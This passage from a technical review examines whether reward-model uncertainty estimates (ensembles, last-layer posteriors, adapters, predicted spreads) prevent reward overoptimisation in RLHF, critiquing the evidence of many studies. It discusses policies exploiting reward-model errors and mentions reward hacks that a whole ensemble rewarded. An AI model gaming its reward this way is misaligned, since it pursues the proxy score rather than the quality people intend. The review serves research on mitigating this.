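Penalising each response separately would average the square roots, whereas this penalty averages the differences from the references before taking a square root. Zhang and colleagues prove that the joint penalty is never more pessimistic than the separate ones. For example, if two responses differ from the references by 3 and −3 along one uncertain direction, and $M_D$ is the identity, the separate penalties are $3b$ each. The joint penalty is zero, because any error in the weight that overrates one response underrates the other by the same amount.

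This cancellation depends on the restriction to the last layer. It is correct if all errors come from one wrong set of weights on good features. If the features misrepresent both responses, the errors need not have opposite signs, and the policy can be wrong about both without penalty.

In the gold-model experiment, ordinary PPO overoptimised on both datasets. AdvPO kept the gold reward high and stayed closer to the starting policy.

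### Model size and uncertainty method

Zhang and colleagues then trained reward models on human preferences and compared the resulting policies' responses to 200 HH prompts and 100 TL;DR prompts. GPT-4 judged each pair once in each order. If the two verdicts conflicted or GPT-4 declared a tie, three people voted. The table gives the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses.

| Comparison | HH | TL;DR |
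|---|---|---|
| Last-layer penalty on each response, against PPO without a penalty | 6.5 | 20 |
| Last-layer penalty on each response, against penalty from three 3B models | 8.5 | 38 |
| AdvPO against PPO without a penalty | 11 | 57 |
| AdvPO against PPO with reference responses | 10.5 | 16 |
| AdvPO against last-layer penalty on each response | 11.5 | 37 |
| AdvPO against penalty from three 3B models | 12.5 | 57 |
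| AdvPO against penalty from five adapters | 46.5 | 68 |

The first row isolates the last-layer uncertainty best. It has 67 wins and 54 losses on HH, a difference that could easily be chance, and 50 wins and 30 losses on TL;DR, which is better evidence. A lot of AdvPO's much larger lead on TL;DR comes from the reference responses, since the lead shrinks from 57 to 16 points when PPO gets them too. The researchers also chose the final models differently. For PPO they took the checkpoint with the highest validation reward, and for AdvPO they took one with high reward whose uncertainty was not still rising, so AdvPO also had a form of early stopping.

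In the second row, the winner has a 7-billion-weight reward model and the loser has three 3-billion-weight ones. According to the formula for this baseline, the small models supply both the reward and the penalty. They also come from OpenLLaMA, a separately trained reproduction of the original Llama. The result could therefore reflect a better reward, better pretraining or better uncertainty, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that the smaller models captured preferences less well. For a developer with a fixed amount of memory, one large model with a last-layer penalty looks like the better choice. Testing whether the last layer gives better uncertainty than an ensemble would require models of the same size, but there are no win rates for the ensemble of three 7-billion-weight models.

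The ensemble also has only three members. By the formula Hahami and colleagues use, a variance estimated from so few has a typical relative error of 100%. This noise largely averages out in a plot over thousands of responses, but it remains in the penalty on each response.

The adapter ensemble lost to AdvPO by a much wider margin than PPO without a penalty did. Margins against a shared opponent don't settle how two methods compare directly, but these suggest that the adapter penalty made the policy worse than no penalty. That conflicts with the results of Zhai and colleagues, even though Zhang and colleagues tried two versions of the adapter ensemble, including one that followed the original paper, and reported the better one. The conflict may arise because one study used a learned gold model as the final judge and the other used GPT-4 and people. The adapter reward models may also have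 been less accurate. Separating the effect of their accuracy from that of the penalty would require a run that optimises the adapters' mean reward without the penalty.

*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) avoids the size of a full ensemble by putting three linear heads on one shared network. The paper compares this design with three separate reward models, all built from a model with 1.3 billion weights, and uses a gold model with 6.7 billion weights. Both versions took the lowest of their three scores as the reward. After 15 epochs of PPO, policies trained with either version reached similar gold rewards, averaged over three seeds, while PPO with a single reward model overoptimised.

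In this experiment, then, sharing everything but the last layer made the results little or no worse. But the separate models started from the same fine-tuned language model, so their features may have differed very little, in which case sharing layers would remove little representation uncertainty. Each separate model was also trained for three epochs, and the shared network for one. The experiment had no version that averaged the three scores, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the heads' disagreement.

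### Later experiments

In a 2025 study, Dai and colleagues ran a newer version of the test with an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 gold model and a proxy based on TinyLlama. Their results support the finding that ensembles reduce overoptimisation, but policies trained on the lowest score in an ensemble still overoptimised. They argue that all the members can make the same error on unfamiliar text, and that uncertainty penalties also lower the scores of familiar, good responses. Their own method does not use a posterior. It gives the lowest possible value to any token that the model of the preference data does not support and leaves the rest unchanged, so it depends on how unusual the text is, not on how uncertain its reward is.

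Coste and colleagues left open what happens when developers keep retraining the reward model on fresh responses, as many do in practice. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulates this with a gold model. Overoptimisation diminished from one round to the next as the reward models came closer to the gold model, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained. Restarting each round from the original policy was the most robust choice, although it limited how far optimisation could go. Each round adds comparisons between responses like those the last policy produced, so one would expect the early improvement if missing comparisons were the main cause of error. The remaining overoptimisation could come from features that the reward models lack, or from each new policy producing text that earlier rounds did not cover.

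## Ensembles of heads, adapters and whole networks on human preferences

Experiments that use a gold model for both the labels and the final evaluation can't show how well ensembles work on real people's preferences. Two studies instead trained reward models on human comparisons, and each varied how much of the network differs between ensemble members. They can therefore help us judge what an uncertainty estimate loses when all members share a frozen part of the network.

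### Heads, adapters and separate networks

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), a different group from the one behind AdvPO, compared three ensemble designs in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble*. All three started from a Llama model with 7 billion parameters that could follow instructions but had not learned to predict preferences. The table gives the size of an ensemble of $k$ members, where the body of the network has $M$ parameters, a linear head has $L$ and an adapter has $A$.

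| Design | What differs between members | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Separate networks | Everything that fine-tuning changes | $k(M+L)$ |
| Linear heads | The last layer | $M+kL$ |
| Adapters | An adapter and the last layer | $M+kL+kA$ |

The body shared by the linear heads was trained along with them, so it could learn features suited to predicting preferences. Versions that use less compute freeze the body and train only the heads. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), for example, trains ten heads of 2,048 parameters each on one frozen Gemma network. Like other last-layer methods, these heads can use only the distinctions that the embedding already makes.

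Zhang, Chen and colleagues used three members in every ensemble and had GPT-4 compare the optimised answers with those of a GPT-3 baseline, following the AlpacaEval benchmark. In best-of-n with 50, 100 and 200 draws, every kind of ensemble had a higher win rate than a single reward model, and the separate networks and the adapters did best. In reinforcement learning the adapters did best, but the researchers could not test the separate networks because PPO would have required keeping several large reward models loaded throughout training.

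They also scored answers on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations.

| Label in the paper | First turn | Second turn | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ens. of Single | 4.70 ± 0.12 | 3.63 ± 0.22 | 4.16 ± 0.14 |
| Linear-layer | 4.73 ± 0.22 | 3.67 ± 0.19 | 4.20 ± 0.10 |
| LoRA-based | 4.86 ± 0.09 | 3.84 ± 0.21 | 4.35 ± 0.12 |

The top row's label is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of these as scores for policies trained with PPO, the one setting where the ensemble of separate networks could not run. The row may refer to a single reward model or to best-of-n. Either way, the differences are small. The adapters lead the heads by 0.15 and the top row by 0.19, and if the errors are standard errors, the uncertainties of those gaps are 0.16 and 0.18.

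All the main results use the mean of the three scores, so they test averaging and not uncertainty. Zhang, Chen and colleagues also tried subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation and found no significant difference. This is weak evidence against the penalty, because three scores give a poor estimate of the spread, and 200 draws correspond to a KL divergence of at most 4.3, about half of what the gold-model experiments reached. *RewardUQ* points out that the study measured only the quality of the final answers, not of the uncertainty estimates.

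Training the adapters directly on the instruction-following model gave poor reward models, so the researchers first fine-tuned the whole network, with three heads, on a noisy preference dataset. They then trained the adapters and heads on a second dataset of human preferences. Most of what the network learned about rewards may therefore come from the first stage, which all ensemble members share. The other designs had no separate final stage on human preferences, so the adapters' small lead could come from the order of the data.

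### Five pretraining runs, five fine-tuning runs

Every ensemble in that study started from a single pretrained model. To find out how much this matters, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained the T5 language model from scratch five times at each of three sizes, with 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion weights. Each run's random seed determined the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each network five times for each task, which gave 25 reward models per task at each size.

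The three tasks were summarising Reddit posts (TL;DR), helpful dialogue, and writing news summaries that agree with their source. The first two had human preference labels. For the third, the reward came from a model trained to recognise whether one text follows from another.

The 25 models had almost the same accuracy on held-out data of the same kind as the training data. The largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy on TL;DR, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The standard deviation was at most 1.2 points for every task and model size.

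They differed much more on responses that optimisation had selected. Eisenstein and colleagues used one model to choose the best of $n$ responses and then scored that response with the other models. The table shows the average scores for TL;DR with $n = 64$.

| Weights | Model that chose | Models from the same pretraining run | Models from other pretraining runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 1.99 | 1.91 | 1.71 |
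| 770 million | 2.91 | 2.74 | 2.35 |
| 3 billion | 2.88 | 2.63 | 2.35 |

Reward models from other pretraining runs scored the chosen summaries much lower than models from the same run did. At the largest size, two models from the same run gave the same summary the top score out of 64 in 43% of cases, compared with 26% for two models from different runs. Agreement between the reward models also fell during reinforcement learning, especially with a weak KL penalty, and it was lower between pretraining runs than within them.

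### How much a shared checkpoint hides

These scores allow a rough estimate of how much disagreement a fine-tune ensemble can't detect. Suppose that each reward model's score for a response is a sum of three parts:

$$r = c + p + s$$

Here $c$ is common to all 25 models, $p$ depends on the pretraining run and $s$ on the fine-tuning seed. A model that picks the response it scores highest tends to pick one for which its own $p$ and $s$ happen to be high. A second model from the same pretraining run has the same $p$ but a different $s$, so the drop in score from the first model to the second measures how much selection inflated $s$. The further drop to a model from another pretraining run measures how much selection inflated $p$.

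If the three parts vary independently across responses and are roughly Gaussian, selection inflates each of them in proportion to its variance. The share of the variance between models that comes from pretraining is then

$$\frac{\text{Var}(p)}{\text{Var}(p)+\text{Var}(s)} = \frac{r_{\text{same run}} - r_{\text{other runs}}}{r_{\text{chooser}} - r_{\text{other runs}}}$$

Applied to the average scores that Eisenstein and colleagues list, the formula gives these shares:

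| Weights | TL;DR, best of 2 | TL;DR, best of 64 | Dialogue, best of 2 | Dialogue, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 73% | 73% | 65% | 64% |
| 770 million | 71% | 71% | 55% | 52% |
| 3 billion | 57% | 53% | 43% | 41% |

So even a very large fine-tune ensemble would miss between two fifths and three quarters of the variance between these models. On TL;DR, its standard deviation would be about 69% of the full value for the largest models and 52% for the smallest.

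The shares hardly change as $n$ grows, so over this range of best-of-$n$ a larger penalty factor $k$ could make up for the missing variance on average, though not necessarily for each response. The shares fall with model size on both tasks. Eisenstein and colleagues stress that the gap between runs does not disappear at 3 billion weights, but reward models are now often larger, and these three sizes are too few to predict what happens beyond them.

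### Averaging helped more than the penalty

The next table gives win rates against the unoptimised policy for the 3-billion-parameter reward models. The judge was a larger T5 reward model trained on the same comparisons. Each ensemble has five members, and the penalty is one standard deviation of their scores.

| Reward | TL;DR, mean | TL;DR, with penalty | Dialogue, mean | Dialogue, with penalty |
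|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% | – | 77.9% | – |
| Fine-tune ensemble | 87.3% | 87.2% | 80.5% | 78.8% |
| Pretrain ensemble | 90.0% | 89.5% | 81.6% | 79.7% |

On TL;DR, averaging over fine-tuning seeds gained 2.0 points, and using different pretraining runs gained another 2.7, compared with another 1.1 on dialogue. Some errors therefore come from the particular pretraining run, and averaging over several runs removes part of them. Subtracting the ensemble's disagreement from the reward gained nothing more at this model size, and on dialogue it lowered the result by almost two points. It helped only with the smallest models on TL;DR, by up to one point. The results support using pretrain ensembles to get a better reward, but they are much weaker evidence that the ensemble's standard deviation warns of errors.

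The judge may have favoured some of the same mistakes, since it was trained on the same data. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison for the largest models, using as judge PaLM 2, a language model that had not been trained on the preference data. Single models again did significantly worse than ensembles in best-of-n. The pretrain ensemble did significantly better than the fine-tune ensemble on TL;DR but not on dialogue.

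Reinforcement learning pushed the policies further. With 770-million-weight reward models on TL;DR, weakening the KL penalty from 0.03 to 0.01 lowered the judge's average reward from 1.51 to 1.43 for a single model and from 1.66 to 1.56 for the mean of a fine-tune ensemble. The reward rose from 1.85 to 2.04 for the mean of a pretrain ensemble. With the smallest reward models, the single model and both ensembles overoptimised. With the largest, the two ensembles reached rewards of 2.36 and 2.37 on TL;DR at the weakest KL penalty, compared with 1.73 for a single model.

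The penalty for disagreement had no consistent effect here either. With the smallest reward models on dialogue and a KL weight of 0.025, the penalty raised the judge's reward from 0.04 to 0.24 for the fine-tune ensemble but lowered it from 1.22 to 0.64 for the pretrain ensemble. In the gold-model experiments of Coste and colleagues, by contrast, the variance penalty added seven or eight points to the win rate in reinforcement learning. Errors in human labels, which all ensemble members learn alike, could explain part of the difference. Eisenstein and colleagues did find several reward hacks that every member of a pretrain ensemble rewarded.

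On the news summaries, the two kinds of ensemble hardly differed, and neither improved much on a single model. The researchers suggest that all the reward models led the policy to the same simple strategy of writing very short summaries.

### What this implies for a restricted posterior

Eisenstein and colleagues argue more broadly from their results that an analytically computed uncertainty set, such as AdvPO's confidence region, covers only the uncertainty from a finite sample of comparisons, not uncertainty about the pretrained representations.

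The law of total variance makes the argument precise. If $C$ stands for the pretrained checkpoint, the variance of a response's reward over everything that could have turned out differently is

$$\text{Var}(r) = \mathbb{E}_C\big[\text{Var}(r \mid C)\big] + \text{Var}_C\big(\mathbb{E}[r \mid C]\big)$$

A method that uses one checkpoint can estimate $\text{Var}(r \mid C)$ for that checkpoint, but it has no direct information about the last term, which is the spread between checkpoints. This is hard to dispute for a last-layer method, because its features are exactly those of the checkpoint or of one fine-tuned version of it.

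This conclusion is an inference for adapters, since the study did not test ensembles of adapters or heads, or a Laplace approximation. The results also count against fine-tune ensembles, which could change every weight and still missed much of the disagreement. Letting more weights vary is therefore not enough if all members start from the same pretrained weights. Most studies that compare a restricted method with "full" ensembles use fine-tune ensembles, which are a lenient standard.

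However, a fine-tune ensemble differs from a posterior because its members agree on weights that the comparisons don't constrain, while a Laplace approximation gives those weights their full prior variance. A posterior over one adapter could therefore have higher variance on a strange response than five fully fine-tuned networks. Whether that extra variance would be large on the responses where different pretraining runs disagree is unclear. Eisenstein and colleagues released all 15 pretrained networks, so one could test this directly by fitting an adapter posterior on one of them and comparing its variance on each response with the spread across five.

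Evidence from other fields mostly supports the view that a shared checkpoint limits diversity. *Deep Ensembles for Low-Data Transfer Learning* (2020) reports that when data for the new task are scarce, networks with different pretraining make better ensembles than networks that differ only in fine-tuning. According to *Diverse Lottery Tickets Boost Ensemble from a Single Pretrained Model* (2022), ensembling copies of one language model fine-tuned with different seeds usually brings only a marginal gain, because the weights stay close to their starting values.

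The most detailed measurements for adapters come from *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026), which used a model that predicts brain activity. Adapters trained from 15 seeds changed the frozen network's predictions in almost the same way, with a correlation of 0.93 between seeds. The part specific to each seed was about a tenth the size of the prediction and had almost no correlation with the measured brain activity. Adding seeds stopped improving accuracy at about 12, but adding a member with a different frozen network still helped. If adapters for reward models behave similarly, their disagreement would be small and mostly noise, which would fit the trouble Zhai and colleagues had with ordinary adapter ensembles.

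One counterexample is *Revisiting Pretraining Objectives for Tabular Deep Learning* (2022), which found that 15 fine-tuning runs from one checkpoint made ensembles about as good as those from separate pretraining runs. Its networks were small and its data were tables, so fine-tuning may have changed the features more than it does in a language model.

Adding members to an ensemble doesn't remove a bias they share. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, consider averaging $n$ reward models drawn independently from the same distribution. They prove that as $n$ grows, the true reward of the policy that is optimal for the average approaches that of the policy that is optimal for the distribution's mean. If all the models come from one checkpoint, that mean is $\mathbb{E}[r \mid C]$, which includes any bias from the checkpoint. The gap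 shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, but with rewards between −1 and 1 and a KL weight of 0.1, the worst-case constant of proportionality is about 5 billion, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee for an ensemble of five.

### Reward models built on different base models

The five T5 networks had the same architecture and were trained on the same text. Reward models built on different companies' language models can differ more. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, trained reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using rank-32 adapters and the same preference data and settings. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

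The Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher, while the Gemma-based models favored words about relationships, such as "love". The same pattern appeared in ten leading public reward models and in the word probabilities of the underlying language models before any preference training. When Christian and colleagues trained on about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then persisted. The Llama and Gemma models became similar only after roughly 100,000 comparisons or more, and both still differed from a model based on Qwen.

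This is the clearest evidence that representation uncertainty is epistemic in the sense used here, because more comparisons reduce it. With fewer comparisons, the same data support different rewards depending on the base model, which a posterior over one adapter treats as fixed. The experiment did not measure such a posterior, which might have been wide enough to include the other model's ranking. It also used one-word answers rather than the long responses that optimisation produces, and the two base models differ in size and vocabulary as well as in pretraining.

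Combining different base models looks like the obvious remedy, but the evidence so far is discouraging. Afrin and Shihab express the value of an ensemble as the number of independent members that would average out error equally well. For $J$ members whose errors have the same variance and an average correlation $\rho$, this effective size is

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

In their test of evaluators from three model families, four ensemble members were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56. Errors in their reference model may have inflated that correlation. Both of their two-member ensembles came from a single family, so they draw no conclusion about whether mixing families helps.

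*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a more direct attempt to prevent reward hacking. Four models, from the Qwen, Llama, SmolLM3 and Mistral families, judged solutions to school mathematics problems. The reward was the average of their log-probabilities for the answer "Yes". It was smoother than a single evaluator's reward, but with extended training it kept rising while the share of correct solutions fell. The experiment used only the average, so it doesn't show whether disagreement between the four models would have warned of this.

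Disagreement between models can't reveal a mistake they all make, and they often make the same mistakes. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) used language models as judges to train smaller models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". When one of four judges from different labs rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it in 76% to 88% of cases. The judges were especially doubtful about the capitals of former states such as Yugoslavia. When the reward was a strict majority vote of five judges, the two trained models refused to name 85% and 95% of the former-state capitals they had known before training.

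The errors of better models may overlap even more. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong option when both get a multiple-choice question wrong, and finds that more accurate models do so more often. These are errors of knowledge, not preference, so the finding may not carry over fully to reward models.

Mixed ensembles also have practical drawbacks. At similar size, the choice of base model alone can change a reward model's performance by 3% to 14%, according to *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025), so adding variety can mean adding weaker members. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that PPO worked significantly worse when the reward model and the policy came from different starting models, and that such combinations are hard to implement because models split text into tokens differently. An ensemble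 of several base models would necessarily include some members that don't match the policy. The PPO results are for single reward models, so they don't show whether averaging would make up for that mismatch.

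## Whether stated uncertainty tracks error on fixed data

When an ensemble leads to a better policy, the improvement may come from averaging the scores or from using disagreement to identify bad scores, and examining the finished policy rarely reveals which. A more direct test omits optimisation and measures, on a fixed set of comparisons, whether the uncertainty is higher where the reward model is more wrong.

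### Calibration and error tracking

Many papers instead report calibration, which needs only ordinary labels but doesn't show whether uncertainty tracks error. Suppose judges prefer the first answer 90% of the time in half of all comparisons and 50% of the time in the other half. A reward model that always gives the first answer a 70% chance is perfectly calibrated, because the first answer wins 70% of comparisons overall. Yet every prediction is off by 20 percentage points. If the model is an ensemble whose members all predict 70%, their disagreement is zero and doesn't reveal these errors.

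Shuffling the uncertainty estimates between comparisons would also leave the calibration of the average prediction unchanged, but the second measurement would detect it. This measurement is the Spearman correlation between the epistemic uncertainty of each comparison and the size of its error. It is 1 if both rank the comparisons in the same order and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. The error is hard to measure because a human label records only which answer won, and an answer with a true 70% chance of winning loses three times in ten even if the model's prediction is exactly right. Researchers therefore need comparisons whose true probabilities they know.

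### Whole networks from one checkpoint

Gleave and Irving (2022) ran such a test in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, with ensembles built from small Gopher-family language models of 117 million to 1.3 billion weights. They gave each ensemble member a new random final layer and trained it on people's comparisons of summaries, in most runs using a different random half of the data for each member. They fine-tuned all the weights, so a restriction to a few parameters can't explain any weakness in the uncertainty. On human labels, the ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated, and calibration improved with more data and larger models.

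To measure errors, Gleave and Irving trained a reward model on the full set of human comparisons and treated its probabilities as the truth. They drew new labels from this "oracle", trained ensembles on part of the relabeled data, and compared the ensembles' predictions with the oracle's probabilities. They measured error as the KL divergence between the two, and uncertainty as the variance of the ensemble members' probabilities. The Spearman correlation between error and uncertainty was 0.25 with 3 members and peaked at 0.36 with 42. They conclude that the uncertainty estimates are better than random but of low quality, explaining at most 13% of the variance in error.

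The figure of 0.36 is hard to interpret because even a perfect estimate would not reach 1. A standard deviation describes how large an error is likely to be, but the actual error still varies by chance. If the errors are Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 1 for half of the predictions and 2 for the other half, a perfect estimate has a rank correlation of only 0.35 with the size of the error. With standard deviations of 1 and 4, the correlation is 0.60. We can't tell how far 0.36 falls short of the best possible value without knowing how much the true uncertainty varied between comparisons.

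Another effect makes the correlation look better than it should. If $p$ is the predicted probability and $\delta$ is a small error in the difference between the two rewards, the measures are approximately

$$\text{KL} \approx \tfrac12\, p(1-p)\,\delta^2, \qquad \text{variance of } p \approx p^2(1-p)^2\,\text{Var}(\delta)$$

The variance of the predicted probability and the expected error both shrink as a comparison becomes one-sided. Even if the reward difference were equally uncertain everywhere, going from a 50% to a 95% prediction would cut the variance by a factor of 28 and the expected error by a factor of 5. Some correlation between them therefore comes from the average prediction alone. The paper does not report the correlation between the error and $p(1-p)$ for a single model, which would be a useful baseline.

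Ensembles of thousands of members seem unlikely to be good enough, though Gleave and Irving suggest they might be, because the correlation rose with the number of members. The relative error of a variance estimate falls from about 100% with 3 members to 22% with 42, so using 42 members already removes most of the sampling noise. If this noise is all that changes with size, the two correlations imply a limit of about 0.37 for an infinitely large ensemble.

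Gleave and Irving's main explanation is shared pretraining. Fine-tuning works with little data because it keeps each ensemble member close to the pretrained network, but this also keeps the members similar to each other. They expect that estimating uncertainty will require several separately pretrained language models, or some way of including uncertainty in pretraining, but they did not test this. Eisenstein and colleagues later found that reward models disagree more when they come from different pretraining runs. This supports the claim that shared pretraining keeps members similar, but it doesn't show that the additional disagreement tracks error. Gleave and Irving also suggest fine-tuning only the biases, so that more members fit in memory. By their own explanation this would help little, since the members would stay even closer to the pretrained network.

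### The features beneath a last layer

*RewardUQ* compares several restricted methods on the same data. The table gives its four methods.

| Method | What training changes | Source of uncertainty | Largest base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian linear head | The last layer | Laplace posterior over the last layer | 32B |
| Multilayer heads | 20 small networks on a frozen embedding | Disagreement between heads | 32B |
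| Adapter ensemble | 8 rank-16 adapters with linear heads | Disagreement between adapters | 4B |
| Dropout | The language model itself | 20 random masks just before the output layer | 4B |

The base models were either generic Qwen3 language models or Skywork reward models, which are Qwen3 models already trained on about 26 million preference pairs. The researchers trained each method on three preference datasets of about 62,000 to 273,000 examples and tested it on RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons.

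To rank the methods, they put an interval around each reward and called a prediction confident if the intervals of the two responses did not overlap. In its simplest form, their ranking score is the share of correct predictions that are confident minus the share of wrong predictions that are confident. The version in the main results also gives some credit for accuracy. With $T$ correct and $F$ wrong predictions, of which $C_T$ and $C_F$ are confident, it is

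$$\frac{C_T}{T+0.2F} - \frac{C_F}{F+0.2T}$$

This score can be high even if the uncertainty estimate contains no information about individual responses. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model makes 500 predictions at 90% and 500 at 60%. It gets 750 right and 250 wrong, and the difference in reward is 2.2 for the 90% predictions and 0.4 for the 60% predictions.

| Interval around every reward | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Ranking score |
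|---|---|---|---|
| None | 750 | 250 | 0.31 |
| ±0.5 | 450 | 50 | 0.44 |
| ±5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ±0.5 intervals raise the score because large leads are more often right, and a single reward model already provides that information. Using the same uncertainty for every response as a penalty would change nothing. *RewardUQ* also measures the calibration of the intervals, but it counts only intervals that are too narrow, so all three rows of the table would have a calibration error of zero.

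The researchers acknowledge that the score involves trade-offs. The simplest form of the score rates a model that is confident in 40% of its correct predictions and 20% of its wrong ones the same as a model that is confident in 70% and 50%. The second model is much worse for a developer who wants warnings of bad reward scores, because it is confident in half of its wrong predictions.

The Bayesian linear head had the highest score in most settings, although the multilayer heads beat it when trained on the UltraFeedback dataset. The base model mattered more than the method, since the two methods that freeze the embedding fell behind the other two on the generic Qwen3 models. Calibration differed little between the methods. For the Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion weights, all four had calibration errors below 0.1 and interval errors below 0.01. Across all settings, interval errors were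 typically below 0.04, but they rose sharply for the multilayer heads on the generic 32-billion-weight model.

A last-layer method is therefore limited by the quality of its features. Starting from a reward model improves the embedding, but it also moves most of the learning outside the posterior. The Skywork features come from 26 million pairs, about 400 times the 62,000 UltraFeedback pairs, and the posterior includes no uncertainty about what was learned from those 26 million. If the network learned from them to mistake length for quality, the Bayesian linear head would inherit the error without any uncertainty about it.

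Better features alone could explain the difference in the Qwen3 results, without any benefit from uncertainty about the inner layers. The dropout method trains the inner layers but adds randomness only just before the output, so its uncertainty is also confined to the end of the network, yet it beat the methods with frozen embeddings. To isolate the effect of the uncertainty, one would fine-tune a single network and then compare a last-layer posterior with a posterior over the inner weights of that same network.

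*RewardUQ* deliberately leaves out optimisation, because many things besides the quality of the uncertainty affect a training run. Its results therefore cover only comparisons that nobody selected for high proxy scores. They also include no ensemble of fully fine-tuned reward models, and for models above 4 billion weights they cover only the two methods that keep the embedding frozen.

### Predicting the spread directly

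Another approach trains the network to output an uncertainty along with each reward. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, gave an 8-billion-weight Llama model two outputs per response, a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$. The probability that the first response wins is then an average over the possible differences between the two rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \int \sigma(t)\;\mathcal{N}\big(t \mid \mu_1-\mu_2,\; s_1^2+s_2^2\big)\,dt$$

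Every weight has a single value, so this is not a posterior. *RewardUQ* classifies such models as estimating aleatoric uncertainty. The labels also constrain the spread only weakly. The first response has about a 78% chance of being preferred if the means differ by 2 and the total variance is 4, or if the means differ by 1.25 and there is no variance. For a single pair, no number of labels could distinguish these cases.

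Sun and colleagues don't use $s$ itself as the uncertainty. They use the average overlap between a response's reward distribution and those of other responses, where the overlap of two distributions is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 s_1 s_2}{s_1^2+s_2^2}}\;\exp\!\left(-\frac{(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2}{4(s_1^2+s_2^2)}\right)$$

In the first of two tests, they reversed a growing share of the training labels. The new model's uncertainty rose until half the labels were wrong and then fell again, while the disagreement between five ordinary reward models showed no such pattern. But disagreement is meant to measure epistemic uncertainty, which random label noise needn't raise. With every label reversed, the new model was confident in the wrong preferences, as any method that learns only from those labels would be.

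In the second test, the uncertainty was lower on ordinary chat than on mathematics, legal questions, Chinese and Japanese, while the ensemble's disagreement was about the same on all of them. The lower uncertainty on chat may not mean that the method detects unfamiliar text, because the overlap also depends on how far apart the rewards are. If every response has a standard deviation of 1 and the means are Gaussian, the average overlap is 0.43 when the means have a standard deviation of 3, and 0.94 when they have a standard deviation of 0.5. A dataset on which the model gives every answer a similar score would therefore appear uncertain even if $s$ never changed.

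Both tests report averages over whole datasets, so they don't show whether the uncertainty is higher on the responses the model misjudges. A better test would compare the uncertainty between categories where the model's accuracy differs. On RewardBench, the model chose the right answer in 96.4% of the Chat comparisons and 96.3% of the Reasoning ones, but in only 50.2% of the Chat Hard ones. An uncertainty estimate that tracks error should be much higher on Chat Hard than on Chat. Sun and colleagues used Chat as their familiar data and give no uncertainty for Chat Hard.

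The overlap is a strange quantity to subtract from a reward, because it is lowest for extreme scores. Suppose other responses have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With the paper's penalty weight of 10, an ordinary response loses 10 points. An overrated response with a mean of 5 and the same standard deviation loses 0.4, and one with a standard deviation of 3 loses 4.1. In both cases the penalty widens the overrated response's lead. The method nevertheless gave the best policy in the paper's reinforcement learning experiment. Its highest win rate against GPT-4o was 54.7%, compared with 50.3% for the best of three ensemble rules, and it did better than a penalty on $s$. The improvement probably didn't come from caution about unusually high scores.

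### Active learning as a test of uncertainty

Active learning can test indirectly whether a model's epistemic uncertainty is informative, without known probabilities. If it is, the model should learn more from labels on comparisons chosen using that uncertainty than from labels on random comparisons.

Gleave and Irving tested three rules for choosing which comparisons to label, using their 417-million-weight models. They repeatedly drew 16 comparisons from the human dataset and revealed the label of the one the rule picked, until they had 4,096 labels. The first rule picked the comparison with the highest variance between ensemble members. The second, a version of Thompson sampling, chose a random member and picked the comparison containing the summary that member scored highest. The third picked the comparison whose predicted outcome was closest to 50%. Over five random seeds, none of the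 rules led to significantly better accuracy than random choice.

Gleave and Irving mainly blame the poor uncertainty estimates, but that explanation is open to doubt. If the rankings by uncertainty and by error behave roughly like correlated Gaussians, picking the most uncertain of 16 comparisons with a correlation of 0.36 gives an error 0.64 standard deviations above average, or about the 74th percentile. Even a correlation of 0.25 would give about the 67th. The variance rule was therefore probably finding comparisons on which the ensemble was more wrong than usual, yet their labels didn't noticeably help. Gleave and Irving raise other explanations that fit this better. The comparisons in the dataset may all be about equally informative, or the selection rule may turn useful estimates into poor choices. They also note that a fixed dataset may lack the most informative pairs, and that generating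 new summaries could supply them.

Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, generated new responses and report a gain from a much more restricted posterior. Their reward model was a Pythia network with 70 million weights. They trained about 6 million of these but applied the Laplace approximation only to the last layer, which has about 512 weights. For each prompt, the method draws a sample from the posterior and takes the response that scores highest under that sample. It then picks a rival response using a setting between 0 and 1. At 0, it picks the rival whose chance of winning is most uncertain. At 1, it favours strong rivals regardless of uncertainty, and values in between mix the two. Another reward model, PairRM, supplied the labels.

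| Setting | Accuracy, 1,400 labels (mean of three runs) | Accuracy, 3,500 labels (one run) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (most uncertain rival) | 59.6% | 58.7% |
| 0.2 | 58.5% | 58.9% |
| 0.5 | 59.7% | 61.6% |
| 0.8 | 57.7% | 61.5% |
| 1 (strong rival) | 59.3% | 63.5% |
| Random pairs | 56.1% | 54.9% |

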